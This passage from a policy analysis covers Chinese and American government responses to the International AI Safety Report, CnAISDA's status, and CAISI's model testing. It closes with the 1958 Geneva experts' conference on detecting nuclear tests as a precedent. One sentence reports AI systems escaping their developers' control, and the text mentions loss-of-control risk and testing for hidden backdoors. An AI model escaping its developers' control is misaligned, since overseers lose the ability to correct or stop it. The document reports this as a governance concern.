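Her centre published a more respectful version five days later, without the joke. In Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), she says that the Report "received much attention in China" and that she found one line thought-provoking, which says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. She also describes Chinese scientists as "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers on AI safety. The two accounts are compatible, since she could easily have teased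 Bengio about the Report's length and praised its content. But the line she praised is about the role of governments, and any government could easily accept it. She did not endorse any finding about what AI systems can do.

The serious disagreement was about open-source models. Fu argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, though he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. The 2025 edition includes both arguments, so Fu and Bengio disagreed about how much weight to give each. Delegations could have the same argument in official talks without disputing any facts.

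Seven months later, in September, TC260 issued a warning about malicious models that was closer to Bengio's position than to Fu's. Her remarks therefore could not be taken as China's settled view of open models.

Fu took up the subject again in a newspaper article, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). It presented China's experience as a source of lessons for others and, as Singer and colleagues note, ended by defending open source against the approach of Western developers. *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, instead opened with Fu's argument that countries can control AI only by working together, then moved quickly to American efforts to hold back Chinese technology.

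### What China Daily reported about the 2026 edition

China Daily, the Chinese state's main English-language newspaper, covered the second edition on 14 February 2026, eleven days after publication. Its reporter, Xu, reported from Washington on a seminar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Stephen Clare, one of the Report's lead writers, told the seminar that the Report was a shared evidence base for decisions about AI.

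The article presents the "urgent need for stronger international coordination" as a central theme of both the Report and the seminar. This is a generous reading of the Report, because the 2026 edition describes harms that cross borders but recommends no policies, as Xu acknowledges near the end. It also suits Beijing, which has long called for global governance of AI and objects to American restrictions on its technology.

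Xu then discusses China's part, including its share of notable models and the progress of its open-weight models. She adds that the Report "highlighted" the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the Chinese companies' safety pledges, though the Report mentions them only briefly.

Xu's article leaves out loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which take up much of the Report. It also leaves out the fact that the United States had no nominee, which would have been an easy criticism of Washington. Xu did include some awkward material: she repeated the warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and quoted a speaker who said that risk management and governance were among the main bottlenecks for such models.

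China Daily would probably not have treated the Report this way if the Chinese leadership wanted to discredit it. But the newspaper writes for foreigners, so the article is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing read or believe.

### Does CnAISDA speak for the state?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese body with the closest ties to the Report's contributors. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of eight institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Three of the Report's four mainland contributors work at these institutions.

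CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with other governments' AI safety institutes. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it did not appear to test models itself, unlike UK AISI, although some of its members did. It also did not seem to have its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

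At its launch, CnAISDA proposed that scientists and governments work together to establish "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines". It also wanted expert panels to identify and assess AI risks around the world. Bengio's panel had published its first full edition less than two weeks earlier, but the excerpt of the proposals that Singer and colleagues reprint does not name it. The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. The Chinese version refers to *further* building scientific consensus, which implies that some already exists. The English version includes early warning *thresholds* for AI systems that could be catastrophic, while the Chinese includes only early warning, so the English commits its writers to somewhat more.

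Whether CnAISDA can speak for the Chinese government is disputed. It describes itself as "representing China" in talks with foreign institutes, and Fu said in Paris that it had "government support". In February 2025, DigiChina, a Stanford University project, found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office. But all its members are subject to state supervision, and some belong to ministries. Singer and colleagues find the claim of official support credible but could not establish which part of the government provided that support. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency.

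Little had changed in public by July 2026, when CnAISDA organised a closed-door dialogue at the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the United States and the UK, and science officials from foreign embassies. According to the Tsinghua hosts' account (Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026), Andrew Yao, one of the Report's senior advisers, named three main kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The first two are central to the Report, but the account does not mention it. The hosts again described CnAISDA as representing China.

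It seems safest to treat CnAISDA as a body that Beijing allows to discuss AI safety with foreigners but has not authorised to make commitments. Foreign scientists can use it to learn how their Chinese counterparts interpret a finding, but a diplomat who needed the Chinese government's agreement would still have to get it from a ministry. Americans face a further obstacle because one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

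### Acceptance, or a cheap seat at the table?

One reading is that China takes part because it accepts the science. Beijing nominated an expert for both editions, and its regulators now warn of many of the same dangers. Xi has spoken of loss of control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion of the year's international meetings. Participants saw views of AI risk converging, partly because of the Report and the UN panel's first report. Their remarks are anonymous and not specifically about China, but they fit this reading. Singer and colleagues also judge that the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

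The more sceptical reading is that taking part commits Beijing to almost nothing. Its nominee cannot bind the government, and the government has never cited the Report, so it has no endorsement to withdraw. China also has reasons to want to take part in international discussions of AI safety, as it was not among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Singer and colleagues think that official support for CnAISDA probably comes mainly from this wish to participate. Sheehan and Singer add that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and actions.

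Beijing has put its political effort into other institutions. The 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 all put the UN at the centre of AI governance. So did a report that the World Internet Conference released in China in November 2025. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, helped lead that project, according to China Daily (2025). China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

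The two readings partly concern different people. The Chinese scientists who work on the Report very probably accept most of it, and they may have helped bring its concerns into official documents. The sceptical reading fits the government's conduct better, because officials have adopted much of the language of AI risk without committing to the Report's account of it. Their preference for the UN does not necessarily mean they reject the science, especially as Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

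The clearest sign of a change would be an official citation of the Report. A citation by someone like Sun Xiaobo, who gave his *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026) as the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, would mean much more than one by a retired diplomat or a professor. Until then, an American negotiator would probably do better to start from Xi's speech and TC260's list of risks, which Chinese officials cannot easily disown, and use the Report's 2026 edition for supporting evidence.

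## How American officials have treated the Report

The United States nominated an expert for the first edition of the Report and commented on drafts of the second, the 2026 edition, but is not among the countries listed in the final version. American officials do not appear to have publicly explained why. Later in 2026 the White House took more interest in the dangers of advanced AI, but it commissioned its own study and did not return to the Report. If a Chinese delegate quoted the 2026 edition in talks, the American side would therefore be hearing from a text that its government had read and declined to support.

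### From 30 countries to 29

On the contributors' page of the 2025 edition, Bengio lists Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American nominee. Khan took part under the Biden administration. The writing period ended on 5 December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and the edition came out nine days after his return. Khan's listing is therefore poor evidence of what Trump's officials thought of the Report.

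By the summer, the department had a different nominee. The UK government's membership list of 4 July 2025 names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at Commerce who dealt with AI and technology. The list does not date her nomination, but Trump's officials probably nominated her, since they had been in office for more than five months by then. The UK government marked the Australian and Philippine seats as awaiting nomination, which suggests it was keeping the list current. So Commerce was apparently still willing to take part in mid-2025.

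There is less evidence about the following months. Bengio still described the panel as representing 30 countries in the first Key Update, in October 2025, and again in the second, in November. The wording is nearly identical in both, so the secretariat may have carried over an old sentence.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists 29 countries, including every country from the 2025 edition except the United States. Readers could easily miss the change because the text refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio's website gives the number of nations as 29.

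Harry Booth's *U.S. Withholds Support From Major International AI Safety Report* appeared in TIME on 3 February, the day the Report was published. Bengio told the magazine that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. Booth called the refusal largely symbolic, since the Report did not depend on American support. He left open whether the United States had objected to the content or was retreating from international agreements. Neither the department nor the White House appears to have given a reason since.

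"Sign" is slightly misleading, because governments do not sign the Report as they would a treaty. Bengio probably meant that Washington did not want to appear among the countries behind it. Staying on the list would have committed the United States to very little, so leaving it changed no obligation. But after the United States left, no one could argue that it and China had both at least put forward someone to review the current edition.

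The withdrawal was also limited to the government. American academics still advised on and helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta reviewed the draft. The final text may even reflect some of the comments that American officials made before they declined to support it.

### The refusal in Paris

A year earlier, the administration had its first public opportunity to respond to the Report at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summit gave the first edition little attention. France, the host, had shifted the emphasis to innovation and investment, and participants discussed the Report in "a back room". Ó hÉigeartaigh is not a neutral witness, because he was a disappointed participant and later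 an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. The programme was also France's responsibility, not Washington's.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. He criticised countries that wanted burdensome regulations and presented the United States as the partner of choice for AI. He warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. His remarks were not about the Report in particular, although it was meant to inform the summit and had come out less than two weeks before.

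The United States then refused to sign the summit's closing declaration, a non-binding text on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it, according to eWeek. RUSI's commentary cites a Times report that the Americans had insisted beforehand that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. Many people at the time speculated that language about diversity and inclusion was part of the reason for the refusal.

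The American refusal to sign the declaration is not good evidence that officials rejected the Report. The UK, which had commissioned the Report, also refused to sign, complaining that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The Commerce Department also still had a nominee on the panel five months after the summit. The reported American conditions are better evidence of what Trump's officials did not want in an international text about AI than of their view of the Report.

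### Possible reasons for the American absence

The explanation with the most evidence is that the United States was retreating from international bodies in general. TIME reported that the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, shortly before the second edition appeared. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) adds that Trump had ordered officials to withdraw from several other global bodies and cut funding for more. An administration reviewing its international memberships could well have dropped a small advisory panel run from London and Montreal.

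But the United States did sign a joint text on AI in February 2026, the Delhi Declaration, at the AI Impact Summit in India. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the other 91 endorsers included China and the EU. The American delegation included an under secretary from Commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Commerce was also the department that had supplied both nominees. The UK had planned to showcase the Report at the same summit. So hostility to international cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, unless the administration saw a relevant difference between a declaration by governments and an assessment by scientists.

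The United States may have objected to the Report's content, but there is much less evidence for this. It commented on drafts and then declined to support the result, as it might if it was dissatisfied with how the writers had responded. But no American official has publicly called a specific finding wrong. The second edition should also have been easier for this administration to accept than the first, because it dropped the sections on bias and the environment.

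Two of the reported conditions from Paris would still have caused difficulty. The 2026 edition discusses loss of control at length, which is close to what people usually mean by existential risk, and describes the Report as a complement to the UN Scientific Panel. The UN also has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. However, the procedures for the first edition allowed a nominee to record disagreement in a footnote. If the secretariat offered the same option in 2026, the United States could have objected to one or two passages without leaving.

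The third possible explanation is distrust of the word "safety". In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The administration also removed the word from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the administration did the same in 2026 for the institute's consortium of companies and universities.

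Warren's nomination also counts against this explanation. She was on the UK's list a month after the institute was renamed, and the Report had "Safety" in its title throughout. The renamed bodies also kept much of their work. The consortium, for example, still has groups on risks and impacts and on chemical and biological security. Officials may have disliked the word, but not enough to leave because of it.

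The broader retreat most likely made participation harder to justify, as did the Report's title and its discussion of loss of control. This is an inference from what the administration did elsewhere. Bengio's account establishes only that American officials took part in the review and then did not support the text.

### The administration's case against international governance

Trump's officials have explained their objections to global governance of AI quite fully. The first concerns adoption. On 20 February 2026, Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that people would not get the benefits of AI if the technology was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control".

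He also presented the American position as better for other countries' independence. MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as offering American technology that works with local data and languages "rather than imposing global standards". The White House calls this "real AI sovereignty". The delegation was there to promote American exports, so this was also a sales pitch, but it may appeal to governments that do not want the EU or China to set their rules.

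The AI Action Plan, the White House's main policy document on AI, criticized international efforts more pointedly in July 2025. It supported cooperation between like-minded countries but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct" that did not match American values. It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On this view, a rival can use an international body to gain influence over rules that American companies then have to follow.

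Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more open to cooperation in June 2026. According to Nextgov, he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw potential benefits in working with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He spoke of coordinating "on the identification of real-world harms", but said the administration had not yet decided how to do it.

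Little of this applies directly to the Report. It sets no standards and recommends no policies, and nobody has to follow its findings. Four of its 92 contributors are from mainland China, so Chinese influence is a weak objection. Helberg's phrase "identification of real-world harms" even fairly describes part of what the Report does. An American sceptic could reply that international assessments tend to lead to international rules, and the IPCC, which inspired the Report, did inform climate agreements that Trump has left. If that is the worry, making the Report more accurate would not bring Washington back.

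### Federal documents and speeches since January 2025

No well-known federal document or speech since January 2025 appears to name either edition. One of the many technical papers that agencies publish may well cite the Report. That would show that some staff had read it, but it would matter much less than a mention in a strategy or a presidential speech.

The table works like the one for Chinese texts. "Similar content, not named" covers safeguards as well as risks. "No known mention" is a weaker label than "no trace". It means only that published accounts do not connect the text with the Report.

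| Date | Text | Who stands behind it | Relation to the Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | Vice President | No known mention |
| 3 June 2025 | Announcement of CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Similar content, not named |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House | Similar content, not named |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | CAISI | Similar content, not named |
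| 20 February 2026 | Kratsios's speech in New Delhi | White House science office | No known mention |
| 5 May 2026 | Release on testing agreements | CAISI | No trace |
| June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary review of models | President | Similar content, not named |
| August 2026 | Questions about CAISI's unpublished reports | Congress | No known mention |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | President and companies | Similar content, not named |

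The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the federal work closest to the Report's subject. President Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's new tasks, listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, break with the past less than his remarks suggest.

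CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are also the main kinds of serious misuse in the Report. Loss of control is not among the examples, and "demonstrable" seems to favour harms that testers can measure over more speculative ones. The Report's 2026 edition covers both kinds of harm. American and Chinese negotiators working from CAISI's and TC260's lists would have cyberattacks and biological weapons in common, but CAISI's list would give them less guidance on loss of control.

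Other tasks put CAISI in competition with China. The Commerce Department told it to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" and to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, weaker than leading American models and easier to misuse. Beijing is unlikely to accept findings about Chinese models from an agency whose instructions describe them as an adversary's, even if its tests are sound. The Report covers some of the same factual questions and compares Chinese and American models without that disadvantage.

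CAISI also has to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This gives the agency with the most relevant expertise a reason to be wary of international projects, although taking part in a scientific review is very different from accepting regulation.

### More concern about AI in 2026, and less published evidence

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

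American officials have classified results that the Report does not include, so they may feel less need for an international summary of published research. But they cannot easily share those results with China, whereas officials from either country can check the Report's public sources.

The administration was uneasy about publicising the testing. Within days, the Commerce Department took down its web page about the agreements without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The testing programme appears to have continued. In June, Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to models before release, so that it could review them for cybersecurity and national security risks. This was a considerable change for an administration whose vice president had dismissed talk of AI safety 16 months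 earlier.

CAISI did not grow to match its larger role. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director, hired in April, lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the office that oversees CAISI, took over as acting director. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

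In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary White House accord. The Report's chapter on loss of control covers similar concerns. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, an opinion piece published a few days before the accord, Gold (2026) argued that the White House and its allies were almost alone in insisting that AI should accelerate without government ground rules. She wrote that even Xi's position differed from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is."

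Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official communications. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new terms create a small problem for talks because the Report uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that American officials may now call "super intelligence", a term many researchers reserve for AI far beyond human ability.

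Control over the centre has also moved towards the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that the centre could gain influence and money. Rejoining the Report would now probably require the agreement of people close to Kratsios, who has been the administration's most explicit opponent of global governance.

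Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. This is perhaps the best evidence that the White House wants a scientific assessment but prefers one of its own. The council could still draw on the International AI Safety Report, and a citation would be the strongest sign so far that the US government accepts any of its findings. If the council covers the same research without mentioning the Report, negotiators could look for findings that appear in both.

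VOA reports that in remarks in late November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", but also said, "we have to watch it". American concern about AI grew during 2026, at least in what the executive branch did and said. It led to voluntary testing, promises from companies and new offices in Washington, but the United States did not return to the Report.

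### Congress and the states

In August 2026, Congress began asking the executive branch why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. By then OpenAI, whose models the government tests, had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Congress's questions were about an American agency's work, and officials could have answered them without taking a position on the Report.

Some members of Congress go much further than the White House. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Her position goes beyond anything in the Report. One member's demand does not commit the House, and hearing testimony commits it even less, because witnesses speak for themselves or their employers. If a witness quoted the Report to a committee, the quotation would enter the congressional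 record but would not become the view of Congress.

The states have done more to turn similar concerns into law. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has a similar transparency law, and lawmakers in seven other states have introduced comparable bills. The 2026 edition of the Report discusses the same kind of framework and notes that a few jurisdictions have started to require such practices.

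Several leading American developers, including OpenAI, have their headquarters in California, which can require them to report incidents under these laws. If the state makes enough of this information public, future editions of the Report could use it as evidence of failures that companies would otherwise keep private. But state officials do not negotiate with Beijing, and only the federal government can accept the Report's account of loss of control on behalf of the United States.

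## How the 1958 Geneva study gave negotiators common technical ground, and where it failed

The scientists at the Conference of Experts spent seven weeks on the single question of whether anyone could detect violations of a ban on nuclear weapons tests. The American and Soviet governments publicly accepted their findings, and diplomats from the two countries began negotiating from them ten weeks after the conference closed in August 1958. The International AI Safety Report has so far not produced findings that two rival governments have publicly accepted.

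The experts' answer was a qualified yes, and it helped to start the talks on a test ban. Within months it was also one of the main points of dispute between the two sides. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) bases most of its account on the negotiating records and interviews with American, British and UN participants, so Soviet motives are less certain than Western ones.

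### An exchange of letters

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet parliament resolved to stop nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the timing made good propaganda. Four days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower asking the United States to stop too.

Eisenhower replied on 8 April with an older American proposal that technical experts from East and West meet to study how to monitor arms control. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, apparently drafted the letter himself and thought Khrushchev extremely unlikely to accept. Khrushchev at first dismissed the idea as a delay. Eisenhower repeated it on 28 April, this time for a test ban, and on 9 May Khrushchev agreed, which surprised most American policymakers. The State Department had sent the second letter without consulting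 the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Nobody had worked out what the United States would do if the experts agreed.

The two governments never settled whether such an agreement would commit them to stop testing. The Soviet government insisted that it would, and the American government insisted that it would not. They went ahead with the meeting anyway, and it might not have happened if either had demanded an answer first.

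American officials had no settled view of a test ban. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe had studied the question since January. Jacobson and Stein describe its members as more or less unanimous that a halt to testing would soon be in the American interest, but the State Department record of its work shows no agreement on whether a halt would be a net military advantage. When Bethe briefed the National Security Council in April, the discussion lasted 45 minutes, about five of them on detection.

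### The delegations

The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, the UK, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other. The equal numbers mattered to the Soviet government, which had tried and failed to get parity in the UN's disarmament talks.

James Fisk, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories and one of Eisenhower's science advisers, led the Western delegation. The administration balanced the American members between supporters and doubters of a ban, and kept out those with the strongest opinions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the preparations records that the allied members were to serve as individual experts, not government representatives. Dulles told the press that the Americans had "a purely scientific technical job" and that he did not expect them to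 need political guidance.

The Soviet government saw the job differently and included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, in its delegation under the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he had a large say in the Eastern position. He later led the Soviet side in the test-ban talks.

The delegations spent the first two days on the agenda. The Soviets wanted everyone to agree in advance that testing should stop if the conference succeeded. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that they then asked for a day's delay, obviously to get instructions, and gave way. After that, the discussions were almost entirely technical.

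### Four methods, and the problem underground

The experts measured explosions in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. They agreed on four methods of detection, which the table lists based on Scoville's account.

| Method | What instruments pick up | What the experts expected of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in air or water | Detects 1 kiloton in the air up to a height of 30 km, perhaps 50 km; detects small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 km away | Meteors and volcanoes can look similar; does not work underground |
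| Debris sampling | Radioactive particles | Detects 1 kiloton in the air up to a height of 10 km, from posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart | Fallout takes 5 to 20 days to reach posts on the ground |
| Radio | The signal from an explosion's gamma rays | Detects explosions on or above the surface at long range | Hard to distinguish from lightning beyond 1,000 km |
| Seismic | Waves through the ground | Identifies at least 90% of 5-kiloton disturbances | Earthquakes produce the same kind of waves |

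For explosions higher than about 30 to 50 km, the experts had almost no data and recommended nothing.

A deep underground explosion leaves only seismic waves to detect from a distance. To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists at the time relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every instrument should record a push first. An earthquake usually pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. One clear pull therefore rules out an explosion, but an earthquake can look like an explosion if the stations miss the pull.

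Only radioactive debris could prove that an explosion had happened, and finding it would require digging. The experts had only one deep underground nuclear test to learn from: Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Investigators knew exactly where Rainier had gone off but still needed more than two months to find any radioactive material.

### How many control posts?

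The number of posts depended on how small an underground explosion the network had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. The Western scientists calculated that these would identify 90% of 20-kiloton underground explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton ones and only 5% of 1-kiloton ones. Fedorov wanted to fill the gaps with existing national seismic stations. The Western scientists objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires on a seismograph so that it recorded a push as a pull.

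Two young American scientists then calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of 1-kiloton explosions, with a clear first movement at five stations each time. Fedorov made it obvious that this was unacceptable.

On 5 August the British physicist Sir William Penney presented a compromise. It kept the American method but aimed for good results at 5 kilotons instead of 1, which reduced the number of posts to about 170. Scoville counts 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gives the total as 170 to 180. Each post would have about 30 specialists. The posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and further apart elsewhere, and 15 to 20 would be in the Soviet Union.

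This network would recognise as natural about 90% of continental earthquakes with signals equivalent to a 5-kiloton explosion. That left 20 to 100 events a year worldwide that could have been explosions of that size or larger. At 1 kiloton, it would recognise only a small percentage of earthquakes as natural.

Choosing 5 kilotons as the level meant deciding how much secret testing a country could tolerate in its rival. That is a question for governments, and measurements could not settle it. Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether Penney's system was an acceptable risk, but he got no answer, so the scientists made the decision.

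### Agreeing on one text

Fisk suggested a report that described all three systems with their strengths and limits. Fedorov would accept only a report that described one. Jacobson and Stein point out that a single system commits governments far more than a list of options does. The two sides settled on a version of Penney's system on 11 August, after several informal, unrecorded meetings.

They got that far because both sides had already shown they would change position. Early on, the Soviet delegation gave optimistic theoretical ranges for the acoustic method. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the actual ranges were much shorter, and the Soviets accepted the correction. The Soviets also resisted using aircraft to collect debris, evidently because they feared spying. After several weeks they agreed to occasional flights over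 national territory, in the country's own aircraft, with foreign observers on board.

The West also made concessions. The final wording on seismic detection was more optimistic than the Americans' first presentation. The two sides argued about high-altitude tests one Saturday from ten in the morning until after eight at night. When the West conceded at the next session, Fedorov complained that his team had spent all Sunday preparing papers to refute the Western position.

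The agreed text left more room for argument about inspections. It says that when the posts record an event the control organisation cannot identify, the organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site. Western governments could read this as a right to inspect every such event, but the text does not specify who decides.

Neither side told the other everything, because neither wanted to reveal how well its detection system worked. Fedorov made one exception when he announced that his country had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, and gave the time of each. The Americans had publicly acknowledged 14. They had planned 32, but two had failed to go off, so the Western scientists concluded that the Soviets must have got the list other than by detecting the explosions, perhaps by listening to American radio traffic.

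### From the report to the talks

The UN's *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958) concluded that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations".

Eisenhower (1958) responded the day after the conference closed, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*. He called the result very important, especially because the Soviet experts agreed with it. He offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report" starting 31 October, and to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did not resume its own. Any extension of the halt would depend on a working inspection system and on progress in other areas of arms control.

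Khrushchev attacked these conditions in an interview that Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, published on 29 August. But he said that his government agreed with all the experts' conclusions and recommendations on a control system. The talks between the United States, the UK and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October. By the Christmas recess, the negotiators had met 28 times and adopted four articles of a treaty.

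### The Hardtack II data

The United States kept testing until the day before the talks began. Its last series, Hardtack II, included eight underground explosions in Nevada. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave seismologists data to compare with Rainier's, and the new data weakened two of the experts' assumptions.

Rainier's signal now appeared weaker than seismologists had thought, at magnitude 4.06 instead of 4.25. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so there were about twice as many earthquakes of similar strength to an explosion of a given size. The first movement of the ground was also fainter than expected. If background noise drowned out the first push, a station might record only the pull that followed, and an explosion would look like an earthquake. American scientists concluded that the signal had to be three times as strong as the noise, not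 twice as strong, as the experts had assumed.

A panel of mostly American geophysicists under Lloyd Berkner calculated the effect. The figures are the number of continental earthquakes each year that the network could not distinguish from explosions.

| Estimate | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
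| Same network, with the Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Network with improvements available in 1959 | 300 | 40 | 15 |

In other words, the network would do at 20 kilotons roughly what the experts had expected of it at 5.

The revision had direct political consequences because it raised the number of inspections required under a Western proposal. In December 1958, the Western delegations had proposed requiring an inspection of every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more, and of a fifth of the smaller ones. At the time, this meant somewhat more than 20 to 100 inspections a year worldwide. With the new data, it meant more than 1,500. Carl Romney, an American seismologist, estimated that between 100 and 600 of the unidentified events would be in the Soviet Union and mainland China.

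The American delegation presented the data on 5 January 1959, without a proposal for dealing with it. Eisenhower felt that his government had to tell the truth, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the findings anyway. His administration had also never decided what size of undetected explosion it could accept, so it had no policy to revise. Tsarapkin refused to discuss the data. He argued, reasonably but also conveniently, that negotiators needed a fixed basis and that the control organisation could deal with new findings once it existed. The negotiators adopted no further articles until the last day before their March recess. They were also deadlocked over the control organisation and vetoes, but the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, later wrote that the new data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered."

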